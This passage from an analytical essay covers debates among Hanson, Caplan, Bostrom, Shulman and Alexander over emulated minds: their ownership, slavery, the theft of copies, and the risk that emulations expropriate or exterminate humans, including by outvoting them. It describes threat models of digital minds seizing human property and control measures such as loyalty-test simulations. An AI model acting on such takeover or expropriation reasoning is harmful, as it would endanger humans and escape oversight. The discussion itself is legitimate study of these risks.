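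Reputation also fails when a whole family becomes obsolete. If nobody will ever hire another Alice, $D$ is close to zero, and even an Alice who loves her relatives has no reputation to protect for them. Hanson's suggestion to train each family for several trades is therefore much more important than it seemed in his list. Without such training or a pension, lenders would have to rely on force when millions of identical workers had the most reason to resist.

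### Humans who belong to no copy family

In Hanson's world, the property law that families of copies use against one another also protects humans. If a family refused to repay its debts to humans, other lenders might become wary of it. Humans who own nothing don't get this protection, and a legal system that ends lives for unpaid rent would probably not help them.

Shulman's superorganisms would weaken emulations' fear of being robbed next if humans were robbed. A family might still fear for its survival as a group, but robbing humans might require only a few dozen families to agree. Humans would have no copies of their own on the joint inspection teams unless they had scanned people they trusted to represent them. Humans' safety would depend on what the first emulations valued. If those emulations cared about humans, stable copies might protect human property for a very long time. If they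 did not, humans would have no court or rival power to turn to.

Emulations' speed makes either kind of protection less reliable. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and expropriations happened as often in emulations' subjective time as they have in human history, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. If emulations ran 260 times faster than humans and had one upheaval per subjective century, a person with fifty years left to live would face 130 upheavals. With a 99 percent chance of keeping their property in each one, they would have about a 27 percent chance of keeping it through all of them. With a 99.9 percent chance each time, the overall chance would be about 88 percent.

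## How emulated workers would be owned, rented and protected from theft, 2014 to 2016

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society that runs on the property and contracts he had recommended to Shulman. (He calls an emulation an "em.") He assumed that emulations are cheap and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, then applied standard results from engineering, economics and psychology to one topic after another. He meant the result as a baseline from which readers could work out variations. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) notes that he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 10 percent of possible futures, but finds it odd that so modest a claim comes with so much detail, including two pages on swear words.

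### A few people, copied many times

Employers could have as many copies of each worker as they liked, so Hanson expects them to want only the best. In his baseline, most emulations are copies of the thousand people best suited to the work, and on The Jim Rutt Show he later spoke of a few hundred. These people would be about as able and driven as Olympic gold medallists or heads of state. The first scans would destroy the brains of volunteers at the peak of their careers, and later scans would be of promising young people, who learn more easily. Each of the biggest copy families would go by a single name, such as John. These families would know one another well and discriminate against workers from rarer ones.

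At any moment, most emulations would be short-lived task copies, which Hanson calls spurs. A worker would split off a copy in the morning to spend an hour or a few hours on one task, after which the copy would end or retire to a much slower speed. Hanson estimates that this cuts costs by a factor of two or three, though the worker never learns what the copy learned. He expects workers to see a copy's end as forgetting rather than death. For longer jobs, employers would copy whole teams. In trades that need many identical teams, the members would start together, socialise mostly with one another, and retire or end together.

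The emulations would live in a few dense cities, where hardware fills about half the volume and cooling pipes much of the rest. Running costs rise in proportion to speed, so a year of experience costs about the same at any speed. Hanson expects most workers to settle near a thousand times human speed. At that speed, emulations up to 15 kilometres apart can meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay. If the economy doubles every month, these workers would live through most of a century between doublings, so their trades would change little during a career. Slower workers would find their skills out of date before they retired. A common speed would let emulations share courts, markets and friendships, but humans would be too slow to join in.

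A thousand families would support Hanson's argument about peace better than the few dozen people he imagined in 1994, because more parties would have to agree before they could rob humans. But in *Variations*, the book's chapter on trends, he predicts that the top few families will slowly gain a larger share of both jobs and capital. He also thinks shifting coalitions of families may dominate the politics of firms and cities. On Overcoming Bias, though, he expects emulations to be wary of copy families that cooperate too closely, much as industrial societies gave up the advantages of strong family clans in exchange for flexibility. This wariness would help humans only if emulations acted on it before the largest families became too strong to restrain.

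### Bostrom's harsher version of the same market

One chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers a world in which no single power takes over. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, the chapter assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, that there is little regulation, and that property is strongly protected. Hanson's assumptions are similar, but Bostrom is much gloomier about how the inhabitants might fare.

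According to the group's notes for the following week, *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom thinks working minds might be much like slaves even if the law did not call them that, and that employers might select minds that like living this way. Firms would often find it convenient to copy an emulation and later turn the copy off. In the long run, competition might favour minds with no experiences at all, which would leave an advanced civilisation with nobody to enjoy it. Most humans might live idly on income from their assets, too poor to buy the medicines and pleasures that the new technology made possible.

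A participant in the group's discussion, presumably Hanson because someone addressed him as Robin, objected to the comparison with slavery. He wrote that most people in history were poor but did not live like slaves, and that poor emulations would have luxurious surroundings and no hunger, cold or sickness unless they wanted them. This addresses the worry about squalor but not control, because an owner could give a slave a pleasant virtual room at almost no cost.

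The disagreement over human poverty is largely about timing. Population growth could make people who live off their assets poor over centuries, but not in Hanson's economy, because no human population doubles in a month. In his scenario, humans would be poor only if they never owned anything or if somebody took what they owned. The reading group similarly concluded in its notes that humans should do quite well if they have some capital, keep most of it and don't multiply too fast.

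### Who owns the worker

Hanson told Gizmodo that supply and demand determine the price of labour but not who owns the labourer. In the book he leaves the law on copying emulations open, because most of his forecasts require only that people create emulations to fill jobs worth a few times the cost of their hardware. The law matters much more for peace, since it determines who gains from the work and who may end a worker's life.

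*The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, treats control over a worker's pain, actions and income as separate property rights that people can bundle in different ways. An owner with full control holds all these rights and forces work by threatening pain. Under mixed control, the worker decides many details of the job and keeps some income. A worker in debt must repay a loan but chooses a job and a home. In a ransom, the owner sells the rights back to the worker and the worker's associates, often in return for a new debt.

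Applied to emulations, these bundles suggest three main arrangements.

| | Owns itself but owes investors | Managed by its copy family | Owned outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives earnings above running costs | The emulation, after loan payments | The family, which divides them by its own rules | The owner |
| Who loses if pay falls | The emulation, then the lender if it defaults | The whole family | The owner, though the emulation may lose its life |
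| Who may order a copy | The emulation, if a lender will pay | The family, perhaps subject to the member's veto | The owner |
| Who may order an ending | The emulation, or the hardware's owner if it cannot pay rent | The family, on terms the member accepted before copying | The owner |

Hanson thinks emulations that can veto copies of themselves would feel more strongly that their lives were their own. Someone who wants a copy would describe the job, the location and the colleagues, and the emulation could refuse. To agree, it would have to be willing to wake up in any of the resulting roles, because each copy learns its role only after the copying.

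In the book, copy families manage much of their members' affairs. A family raises money, negotiates with employers, buys goods in bulk and coaches its members using the records of millions of similar lives. It may also buy a stake in the firms where its members work, which gives firm and family reason to trust each other. This arrangement spreads risk, but it leaves a dissenting member in a weak position, because that member would depend on the same group for money, bargaining with employers and close family ties.

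Hanson thinks emulated workers could be owned outright, but that owning them would bring little profit because they would barely earn their running costs. A reader of his post on slavery gave the example of an emulation that earns 0.1 percent more than subsistence, where monitoring that costs 0.1 percent would use up the owner's entire gain. Hanson adds that slavery hurts motivation, which complex jobs require, and that an emulation short of money could stay free by running more slowly. He concludes that debt should be good enough for most jobs.

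Hanson's own estimates make slavery look more profitable than this. He expects wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, which leaves room for a large margin. If a worker costs $5,000 a year to run and earns $10,000, an owner who cancelled its leisure, savings and retirement could keep up to half the wage. The margin would be larger for a new skill that only one family had. A shortage of slaves wouldn't limit the practice either, since Hanson concedes that copies of a single enslaved worker could fill a whole sector if the law allowed slavery.

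### What a trained worker would rent for

Natural talent would earn almost no premium in this economy, because clever emulations would be as easy to copy as any others. In a passage of the book quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib, Hanson expects firms to hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, since lawyers would no longer cost much more than janitors. Wages would still differ enough to cover each trade's training costs.

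Suppose, to use invented figures, that an investor wants a designer of cooling systems. She runs 200 copies of a promising engineer through ten years of varied study, at $5,000 per copy-year for hardware and power, which comes to $10 million. Teachers and tests cost another $10 million. She keeps the best designer and expects to hire out copies of it for five years before somebody trains a better one. Let $h$ be the running cost per copy-year, $T$ the cost of training, $N$ the number of copies at work and $L$ the number of years she can hire them out. The yearly price that just recovers the training cost is

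$$p = h + \frac{T}{NL}.$$

Years here are years of the emulation's experience. At a thousandfold speed-up, each takes less than nine hours of calendar time, and the ten years of study take about four days. The formula leaves out interest because it would be under 1 percent per year of experience even if money doubled every month.

| Copies at work | Training cost per copy-year | Yearly price |
|---|---|---|
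| 100 | $40,000 | $45,000 |
| 1,000 | $4,000 | $9,000 |
| 10,000 | $400 | $5,400 |
| 1,000,000 | $4 | $5,004 |

The difference in price covers the cost of training rather than a higher standard of living, so a designer in a trade with only a hundred jobs may live no more comfortably than a clerk with a million copies.

The investor might charge more than this at first. If clients have been paying $8,000 for equally good work and want 10,000 designers, she could charge almost $8,000 and make about $130 million over the five years after repaying the training. Profits like that attract rivals. If another investor spends $20 million training an equally good designer, both have already paid for training and gain from any hire above $5,000, so they will probably undercut each other until the price is close to $5,000. Neither would then recover the $20 million. A potential rival who foresees this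 may not enter, so a trade with only one good supplier could stay expensive for a while.

A better worker would displace all 10,000 copies, as in Shulman's example of the programmers. If a rival's designer does 10 percent more work in a year and rents for $5,400, clients pay about $4,909 for the amount of work the first designer does in a year. That is less than it costs to run a copy of the first designer.

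Who suffers depends on the form of ownership. If the first designer's copies rented for $5,400 until the better designer appeared after two years, they would have repaid $8 million of the training cost, with $12 million remaining. Copies that had borrowed the money would owe $1,200 each, have no income and face eviction, and their lenders would lose most of what they lent. A family with a million members in other trades could cover the debt for $12 a member, then retrain the designers or retire them at low speed. An owner would lose the $12 million and have no financial reason to keep the copies running.

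Family management therefore looks safest for humans at such moments. Bankrupt copies would have creditors to escape, some of them human, and slaves awaiting deletion would have even more reason to resist. A family that can look after its members gives them something to lose by rebelling, but it can look after them only while most of its trades are doing well. If several failed at once, the family would become a far larger group of desperate debtors.

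### Stolen copies

All of this assumes that whoever pays for the training controls the copies. Someone who steals one copy of the cooling designer pays only for hardware, and could rent out copies of the stolen worker for $5,100. An honest trainer who matched that price would recover at most $5 million of the $20 million, even with no loss of clients. If such theft were common, few people would pay for training. Hanson therefore describes the theft of minds as a threat to the economic order.

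Theft exposes an emulation to much worse than lost income. Hanson warned of enslaved copies in 1994, and in the book he adds torture and the loss of secrets. The thief could put the copy in a simulation of its ordinary office and let it reveal a client's plans without knowing it had been stolen. Copies that were never stolen would suffer too, because the thief would hold a mind that shared their memories and knew how they bargain.

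Hanson thinks emulations would guard against theft by taking great care when travelling as files, keeping reliable records of their copying history, and checking the identity of anyone they dealt with, which would make stolen workers harder to sell openly. Surveillance, secure operating systems and tiny tags on equipment would help owners protect their property. He also expects mind theft to provoke great moral outrage and inspire charities to fight it. Some emulations would let anyone copy them for free, which would remove the profit in stealing them but would not stop sadists.

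Police could search for stolen copies without exposing everyone's private affairs. In *Rules*, the book's chapter on law, Hanson suggests that an isolated police copy could examine private data in detail and then end, revealing only that it had found no violation. Shulman had proposed a similar method for treaty inspectors. Police would still need access to the computers where thieves hide.

Ransom sometimes freed human captives, but it would work badly for stolen emulations. If a family paid to have a stolen member returned or deleted, the thief could keep another copy and demand more money. Prevention therefore matters much more than it does for kidnapping. Hanson treats a world with harder computer security problems as a variation on his scenario, so his baseline assumes adequate security, which Eckersley and Sandberg thought would decide whether emulation was safe.

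### Who pays for a copy's crimes

Fines and prison sentences would do little to deter a task copy with an hour to live. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson describes copy families as legally liable for what their members do. A family would then regulate its members to protect its money and reputation, which he expects would make emulations fairly trustworthy. Many early societies made clans pay for their members' wrongs, partly because relatives could restrain offenders whom police could not reach.

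Suppose a copy can steal $50,000 and the police solve half of such thefts. If the copy's family must pay more than $100,000 for each solved theft, it loses money on average by tolerating thieves, so it has reason to watch its members. Copying would also make intent easier to prove, because a court could consult an archived copy, saved just before the crime, to find out what the offender knew and wanted.

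A large family of copies could insure itself against ordinary wrongdoing. If each of a million members has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $50,000 of damage in a year, the family can expect about 100 cases, costing $5 a member. But insurance relies on misfortunes being mostly independent, and copies share the same weaknesses. If some new temptation led 1 percent of the family to cause that much damage each, the cost would be $500 a member, a tenth of what it costs to run one for a year. An outside insurer covering many families could absorb that loss more easily. It would also want to inspect each family's conduct before setting a premium, which would give humans another safeguard against a dangerous family.

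In the reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant proposed that the law treat all copies of a person as a single family, responsible for supporting its members and liable for their crimes. Another objected that copies gradually become different from one another, so the law would need a rule for when one may leave. The critic added that a family allowed to kill its members could abuse them by threatening to do so. The first participant suggested a service like child protection, which would move mistreated copies to other families. That would help, but a family would be reluctant to accept liability for the crimes of members it could not control, so any protection for copies would weaken the case for making families liable.

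None of this would deter an attack on humans by most of the leading families, because no court would be left to hold them liable. Hanson says emulations would have to try harder than people do now to insulate legal decisions from coalitions. Loyalty tests might do more to prevent a plot from forming. In his scenario, emulations would agree to spend some time in simulations they could not tell from reality, and would be especially loyal in unusual situations in case one was a test. An emulation invited to help rob humans would therefore be wise to report the invitation. This protects humans from ordinary conspirators, but not from family leaders who run the tests and could reward disloyalty to humans.

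### Humans as retirees

Biological humans are a minor part of the book. Hanson writes that they are hard to predict because they are on the edge of the new society, and that they would have little time to adapt because they would live through only days while a typical emulation lived through years. Their world would look much as it did before, apart from outside changes such as war, new products, and shifts in wages, rents and interest rates.

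Humans as a group would start out owning everything the new economy grew from, so Hanson thinks they could retire on land, stocks, bonds and patents. With the saving rates used earlier and human wealth doubling every month, their wealth would double 24 times in two years, but their share of all wealth would drop to less than a fifth.

Hanson again cites shared institutions and social ties as reasons to hope that emulations would leave this property alone. He adds a reply to the objection that emulations never expect to become human. Emulations would retire too, he writes, and their retirees would be vulnerable in similar ways to humans.

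If long-lived workers retire after a century of experience and the workforce doubles every month, retired emulations would soon be about as numerous as long-lived workers. Running at human speed, each retiree would cost a thousandth as much to run as a worker and would need courts and banks that run at the pace of human ones. But retirees would also have working relatives who could defend them, so working emulations could easily write a rule that protected their own retirees and left humans out.

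Social ties look weaker as a protection. In the baseline, humans live far from the cities where emulations work, and most emulations descend from about a thousand people whose brains the scanners mostly destroyed. A ten-minute telephone call with a human would take about a week of a typical emulation's life. Hanson expects emulations to feel gratitude towards humans but not respect. He says his hope depends on closely connected institutions and many direct friendships, but the society he describes would make both difficult to maintain.

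### An era of a year or two

Hanson expects the age he describes to last only a year or two of calendar time, partly because the economy doubled seven to ten times in each of the foraging, farming and industrial eras. Ten doublings at one or two months each would take ten to twenty months, after which some new way of growing might replace emulations as the main source of change. He calls these projections "fantastic" and admits that they rest on a few data points and on patterns that nobody understands well.

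A typical emulation would experience a year or two as one or two thousand years, or ten to twenty successive working careers. Humans' property would have to survive all the political changes of that period, and Caplan thought it probably would not. In a reply to him on Econlib (2016), Hanson said he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and could say little about what would happen to humans after the era ended.

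The scenario's short duration also limits how much comfort humans can take from it, even if everything goes well. A forty-year-old might expect to live another forty years, and Hanson's account covers at most two of them. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he said he did not know what would come next, but that humans and retired emulations would both care greatly about it. Retired emulations would be humans' most likely allies in trying to preserve property rights in that next period, because they too would be slow, would live on savings, and could die if the institutions around them collapsed.

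## Slavery and group conflict, the objections of 2016 and 2017

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague and fellow economist, doubted that working emulations would treat humans as fellow retirees. On Econlib in June 2016, he argued that the outcome depends on how human the emulations' minds are. If emulations are robot-like, humans will keep running business and politics, and nobody will rob or kill them. If emulations are human, they will "probably do terrible things" to the first humans who meet them. Humans would own most of the wealth while being heavily outnumbered and contributing nothing. Within a few of their own generations, emulations would also have a separate identity and friends. Three 25-year generations would take 27 days for emulations running at a thousand times human speed.

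Caplan expected humans to be safe because he thought owners would pick robot-like minds. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today but would still resemble them. He noted that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that historians still understand them by analogy with people today. This reply counts against his hopes of peace, because the more emulations resemble humans, the more Caplan's second warning applies.

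### Why owners might prefer slaves

In July 2016 Caplan set out his slavery argument in five steps:

1. Most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them either.
2. Humans would at first decide whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. With no moral or legal barrier, they would follow their own interests, and slavery would be one of their options.
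3. Apart from morals and law, an employer's only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is ignorance of what each worker can do.
4. Copying removes that ignorance. An owner can run a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and threaten every other copy with terrible pain for achieving less.
5. Human control would last. Kind treatment would cost more and more as the economy grew, and workers bred for docility, like farm animals, would be unlikely to organise a revolt.

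The third and fourth steps depend on how threats work. As an invented example, suppose clerks can process between 60 and 140 forms a day, but their overseer doesn't know how many each clerk can process. With a quota of 100, the overseer punishes about half the clerks for missing a target they cannot meet, while the best clerks stop at 100. An owner who has watched thirty copies of one clerk all reach about 120 can set their quota at 115 and will rarely have to carry out the threat. Caplan's own example on Econlib is a master who executes everyone below the 90th percentile of output and so has to kill 90 percent of the slaves.

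This works best for output that is easy to count. A reader of Caplan's next post pointed out that slavery suits a task like picking cotton, where slacking is easy to see. An engineer can keep a good idea to herself without anyone noticing, and if the problem is new, earlier tests on her copies reveal little about what she could have done.

Hanson argued from research on motivation that threats of pain help only with routine physical work. Caplan replied that this research covers workers who are free to quit, and that an employer who threatened them would lose them. His counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not leave, feared execution if they failed, and built a bomb quickly. Caplan is right that studies of free workers cannot show whether threats work on people who cannot quit, but the scientists are a single case, and patriotism and privileges also motivated them.

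Docility makes slavery even cheaper. Caplan wrote in Econlib (2016) that owners once sent defiant slaves to "breakers" because obedient slaves need less intimidation, and that copying an obedient person gets the same result faster. Hanson had imagined a very docile workforce in 2008, so he was poorly placed to call this absurd.

Caplan called his scenario a great outcome because humans would be rich and safe, and emulations, which he does not believe would be conscious, would feel no pain. If he is wrong about consciousness, the same scenario is a vast society of slaves living under threat of torture. It also protects fewer humans than he suggests. Hanson reports in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that Caplan checked five random pages of his book and objected that humans would hold all the wealth because emulations would own nothing. Emulations would then have no property rights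 of their own to lose, so only their obedience would protect humans. But a few people who owned most of the emulations could use that obedience against everyone else, as Shulman had warned.

### What the history of slavery suggests

Caplan had told Hanson to read the economics of slavery, so Hanson did and published a review on Overcoming Bias. He found that slaves had usually been a minority even where slavery was common, and that about 0.3 percent of people are slaves today, mostly through debt bondage. War created most slaves in the past. A victor who could not hold the conquered land and feared that the losers would recover and retaliate could kill or enslave them.

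Slave populations then usually shrank until the next war. Hanson attributes this to high interest rates, which made it unprofitable to raise a child for its future labour. Because owners gave little weight to distant returns, they also worked slaves to death, which provoked more revolts. In the American South, unusually, owners raised slaves from birth because interest rates were low, peace lasted and the law banned slave imports.

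This history is less reassuring for emulations than Hanson suggested. If slavery stayed limited because slaves were costly to raise and hard to capture, copying removes both limits, since an owner can add another adult worker as soon as the hardware is ready. Hanson had conceded this point, so his argument depended on demand, specifically on whether slavery gets more out of workers than other arrangements do.

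He listed the forces that now reduce demand for slaves: moral censure, strong states, fewer wars, better credit markets, rising wealth, more automation, and complex jobs in which a resentful worker can do a lot of damage. Easier monitoring and fewer chances to escape increase demand. He expected most of these trends, apart from rising wealth, to continue among emulations, so he thought debt would be good enough for most jobs.

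Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, corrected two of Hanson's claims in the review. Hanson had put slaves at about 10 percent of the population of the American South, but the share ranged from at least 25 percent in Tennessee to 57 percent in South Carolina. Hanson had also suggested that poor credit markets might explain why owners there did not turn slaves into debtors, but historians have described well-developed credit markets in which people borrowed money to buy slaves. So slaves can be a majority in a market economy, and good credit does not by itself replace slavery with debt. Hanson's other explanation remains, that threats of pain were especially productive on plantations. His conclusion now depends almost entirely on emulations' jobs being very different from plantation work.

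He also had some evidence about docility. Slave buyers in the South paid more for men, for artisans' skills and for a guarantee that the slave would not run away, but he found no price data on docility itself. Personality researchers group docility with passivity, which tends to go with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive in most jobs. He later added that the best-paid actors, athletes and writers supply the whole world, so audiences could choose the most docile ones but don't. However, this example shows which free workers earn the most, while an owner would care about what is left after the cost of keeping the worker under control.

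Hanson's strongest objection is to Caplan's second step. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that the first scans would be destructive, so the people scanned would either expect decent treatment for their copies or die against their will. The first emulations would therefore probably start out free in a country that enforces its laws against killing. This argument offers less protection for later copies, and Hanson admitted that he could not promise attitudes to slavery would stay the same.

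### An owner who is away for years

Peter McCluskey raised a practical difficulty in a comment under Caplan's five steps. A human owner who inspects the workers once a day leaves them alone for three or four years of their time. (At exactly a thousand times human speed, the gap is 2.7 years.) McCluskey compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago, where slavery did not work well. The top managers might run fast enough to do a thousand or more years of work between inspections.

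He thought a firm under close human control would change too slowly to compete with one whose managers could use their own judgement, or with one that emulations had founded for themselves. He thought the managers would probably sympathise with emulated workers, as human managers do with human ones, but he was less sure that they would sympathise with humans.

An owner could hire fast emulations as overseers, and Caplan notes that planters chose field overseers for their lack of sympathy. But a fast overseer would experience almost three years in a single day, so even a loyal one would have time to reconsider. Restoring it from a saved copy every morning might keep it loyal but, like Shulman's restarts, would erase what it had learned. Human owners of fast slaves would therefore depend on fast managers, and Caplan's fifth step, that initial human control will last, looks much weaker than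 the rest of his argument.

### The bet that never was

Caplan's argument starts with the prediction that people would treat emulations worse than they treat mammals, and closer to the way they treat characters in a video game. In July 2017 Hanson challenged this on Overcoming Bias, using a survey that Gray and colleagues had published in *Science* in 2007. They asked 2,400 people to compare 13 characters in pairs, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot, on capacities such as pain, planning and self-control. A single factor they called experience, which covers hunger, fear, pain and joy, explained 88 percent of the variation. A second, agency, explained 8 percent. The higher a character scored on experience, the more people tended to want to avoid harming it, with a correlation of 0.85.

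Hanson inferred that people judge how human something is on roughly one scale, and that what it is made of has little separate effect. The robot scored low because people thought it felt nothing, whereas an emulation would be more articulate and expressive than most humans. He offered to bet $10,000 at even odds on a larger survey that included robot characters like those in the television series *Westworld* and *Battlestar Galactica*. He would win if people saw the robots that acted as if they had feelings as creatures to avoid hurting.

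Caplan declined on Econlib. He put little trust in any single paper on such an odd topic, thought Hanson had misread this one, and doubted that survey answers would predict behaviour, since most people who endorse vegetarianism still eat meat. Instead, he offered one bet that no country with more than 10 million people would give an AI the right to quit its job, and another that the United States would not extend the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, to AIs. Hanson would pay at once, and Caplan would pay him if either change happened while both were alive. The right to quit is a better test of their disagreement than any survey, because Caplan's case for threats assumes that emulations lack it.

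On 19 July Hanson offered anyone a new bet, again for $10,000 at even odds, on the next published survey of similar size and care with at least twice as many characters. He would win if two factors explained over 80 percent of the variation and neither was about what the characters were made of. A day or so later, in Econlib (2017), Caplan pointed out that people had rated the robot's experience near zero, below that of a dead body. He offered to bet up to $500 that an emulation would score under 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a fetus scores about 0.5. Hanson did not like that bet, and Caplan wrote that they had found no terms both could accept. No later agreement between them appears to be on record.

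Hanson did make a different bet, with Joshua Fox, on whether emulations or some other kind of AI will be first to control more computing power than humans do. The loser will owe whatever $3,000 invested in a broad stock fund at the start of the bet is worth by then. No human brain has been emulated yet, so Fox looks much more likely to win.

Later evidence on sympathy slightly favours Caplan. In an online study that the Sentience Institute describes, 975 people rated 26 entities and judged ChatGPT about as able to feel pleasure and pain as a rock. Fluent speech is evidently not enough to convince people that something can feel. An emulation would have a stronger case, because it would remember a childhood, insist that it could suffer, and might have a human sister who agreed.

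### Altering minds instead of choosing them

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, had reviewed Hanson's book a few days before Caplan did. He thought owners could alter the minds they had instead of searching for docile people. They could apply something like a stimulant to chosen parts of an emulated brain, which has no body to harm, and reload a saved copy if the mind broke down. They could also take over the brain's reward centre, which makes some experiences feel good. Alexander considered a worker whose boss controls it worse off than a slave, since a slave can at least want to be free. He expected such workers to become "effectively inhuman", parts of an economy that might one day need no people.

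Hanson answered in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that evolution kept most human traits because they were useful. Workers who take breaks get more done whatever their motivation, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and friendship help people form the alliances that many jobs require. He added that Alexander, who wrote long essays while working a demanding medical job, was the sort of person the new economy would copy almost unchanged. His argument is a reasonable guess about early emulations, whose owners would barely understand what they were altering. It becomes less convincing as experiments accumulate, and Hanson said he offered no long-term assurances.

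Alexander was more hopeful about biological humans. He pictured them as a "doddering Neanderthal aristocracy" who could spend as much on a cheeseburger as it would take to keep thousands of emulations in luxury. He accepted Hanson's reasons for thinking they could keep their wealth, at least for a while, perhaps in enclaves like those of the Amish. But those reasons would be much weaker if owners altered workers as thoroughly as he feared, because a worker who cared only about its task would not worry about being robbed next, and would presumably rob humans if that were the task.

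Alexander also joked about how badly slow retirement might end. An emulation that retires to a thousandth of human speed lives beside workers who run a million times faster, so more than eleven days pass for them in each second it experiences. Some of those workers have nuclear weapons, and he expected a war to destroy the retiree's data centre within a couple of minutes of the retiree's time. Humans would face the same problem, though less severely.

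### Forty generations in a year

In his first review, on Econlib, Caplan had already put a number on the compounding danger that Bostrom and Shulman later described. Even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, he wrote, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent. Let $p$ be the risk in each generation, $s$ the speed-up, $g$ the length of a generation in experienced years, and $T$ the number of calendar years. The chance of at least one expropriation is then

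$$R = 1-(1-p)^{n}, \qquad n = \frac{sT}{g}.$$

Caplan's yearly risk of 40 percent requires about a hundred generations a year, which means a speed-up of 2,500 if a generation lasts 25 years. At the speed-up of 1,000 that Hanson gave on The Jim Rutt Show, 40 generations pass in a year, so Caplan's risk of 0.5 percent per generation comes to 18 percent a year. A risk of 1 percent per generation comes to about 33 percent a year. To keep the yearly risk below 5 percent, the risk per generation must be below about one in 800.

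Hanson first responded that he had offered only a hope. Caplan then asked him whether the calculation was wrong and, if so, why. They debated at the Soho Forum in New York in October 2016, and Caplan reported in Econlib (2016) that Hanson had eventually admitted to a 30 percent chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year. Hanson replied in a comment that he had intended to say "at most, not at least". Even as an upper limit, 30 percent is close to what the formula gives for a risk of 0.9 percent per generation.

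The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that risk follows experienced time. Some of the risk surely would, since emulations could form parties, rewrite laws and come to resent their landlords at their own speed, and a change of law could transfer shares and bank balances without any physical movement. Other causes of conflict, such as droughts, the building of heavy weapons and provocations by humans, depend on calendar time. The assumed length of a generation is also doubtful for minds that do not have children. If political change comes when one set of workers retires and another takes over, and careers last an experienced century, only ten turnovers happen in a calendar year, and a 1 percent risk in each adds up to less than 10 percent.

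The formula also assumes that the risk in each generation is the same and independent of what happened before. But a 1 percent risk may partly reflect uncertainty about what kind of society emulations will build. Suppose one possible society in ten is hostile enough to carry a 10 percent risk per generation, and the other nine carry none. The average risk in the first generation is still 1 percent. After forty generations, nearly every hostile society would have attacked, but none of the peaceful ones would have, so the cumulative risk never exceeds 10 percent.

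Finally, the risk might change over time. It could fall if obeying the law became a habit, so that after twenty peaceful generations hardly anyone thought of robbing humans. Caplan expected it to rise, because emulations would become less like humans with each generation. The table starts from a 1 percent risk in every case and covers the one or two calendar years that Hanson expected the era to last.

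| How the risk behaves | Chance within one year | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 percent in every generation | 33% | 55% |
| Only a tenth of it follows experienced time, and the rest follows the calendar | 4% | 8% |
| One society in ten carries a 10 percent risk, and the others none | 10% | 10% |
| Falls by a twentieth with each generation | 16% | 18% |
| Rises by a twentieth with each generation | 71% | Almost certain |

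The direction of the trend matters more than the starting figure, and human history gives mixed evidence about it. Some minorities have become safer as their country's laws aged, and others lived peacefully among their neighbours for centuries before a massacre. Caplan's view of sympathy offers a reason for hope that he did not use. He thought Americans would not enslave Canadians even if it were profitable, because they care about people they have never met. Emulations with human minds would start with the same sympathy, and an employer who kept copying from early saves would keep producing workers who remembered having recently been human. The drift that Caplan feared would be fastest in copy families where each generation was trained from the one before rather than from the original scan.

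If habits of law settle at the rate in the table, about half of the danger falls in the first four months. Human parliaments and courts could do very little in that time, so humans would have to rely mostly on laws and contracts already in force when the first emulations started work.

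## Votes, welfare and limits on copying, 2014 to 2026

In a democracy, a majority can change the laws that protect humans. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that copying would make digital minds (emulations and any other software with interests of its own) an enormous majority, so ordinary democratic principles would give them control of welfare payments and property law. Emulations could then take humans' property by winning an election, without a revolt.

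### Buying a majority

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a country has 10 million voters and 40 percent of them support a party that wants to cancel all debts owed to humans. The party trails by 2 million votes. One of its supporters is an emulation called John, whose copies will all vote as he does. If an emulation costs $5,000 a year to run at human speed, a copy that exists only on polling day costs about $14, so John can buy a majority for about $27 million.

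Requiring voters to have lived in the country for a year would raise the price of a majority to $10 billion if the copies ran at human speed, but slower copies cost less to run. At a thousandth of human speed, each copy would cost $5 for the year and a majority would cost $10 million. The copies would experience the wait as less than nine hours. A rule that counted experienced years would work better, because an experienced year costs about $5,000 at any speed. But the resulting $10 billion would still be far less than the value of the debts if they are worth a trillion dollars.

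John's opponents could copy themselves too, so whoever could afford more copies would win the election. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either give up one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

### A payment that creates its own claimants

Welfare fails in a similar way. Many people propose a basic income, an equal payment to everyone, as the remedy if machines take human jobs. Let $F$ be the yearly budget, $H$ the number of humans, $E$ the number of emulations and $c$ the cost of running one emulation for a year. Each person receives $P = F/(H+E)$. As long as $P$ is greater than $c$, a new copy can live on the payment and have something left over, so someone has a reason to make it. Copying stops when $P = c$, which happens at

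$$E = \frac{F}{c} - H.$$

With a budget of $200 billion and 10 million humans, each human at first receives $20,000. If an emulation costs $5,000 to run, copying continues until there are 30 million emulations and everyone receives $5,000, which may be too little to keep a human alive. Doubling the budget raises the number of emulations to 70 million but leaves the payment at $5,000. If slow copies count as full claimants, the original budget eventually supports 40 billion recipients on $5 each. Copies that also earn wages can live on smaller payments, so the payment falls further.

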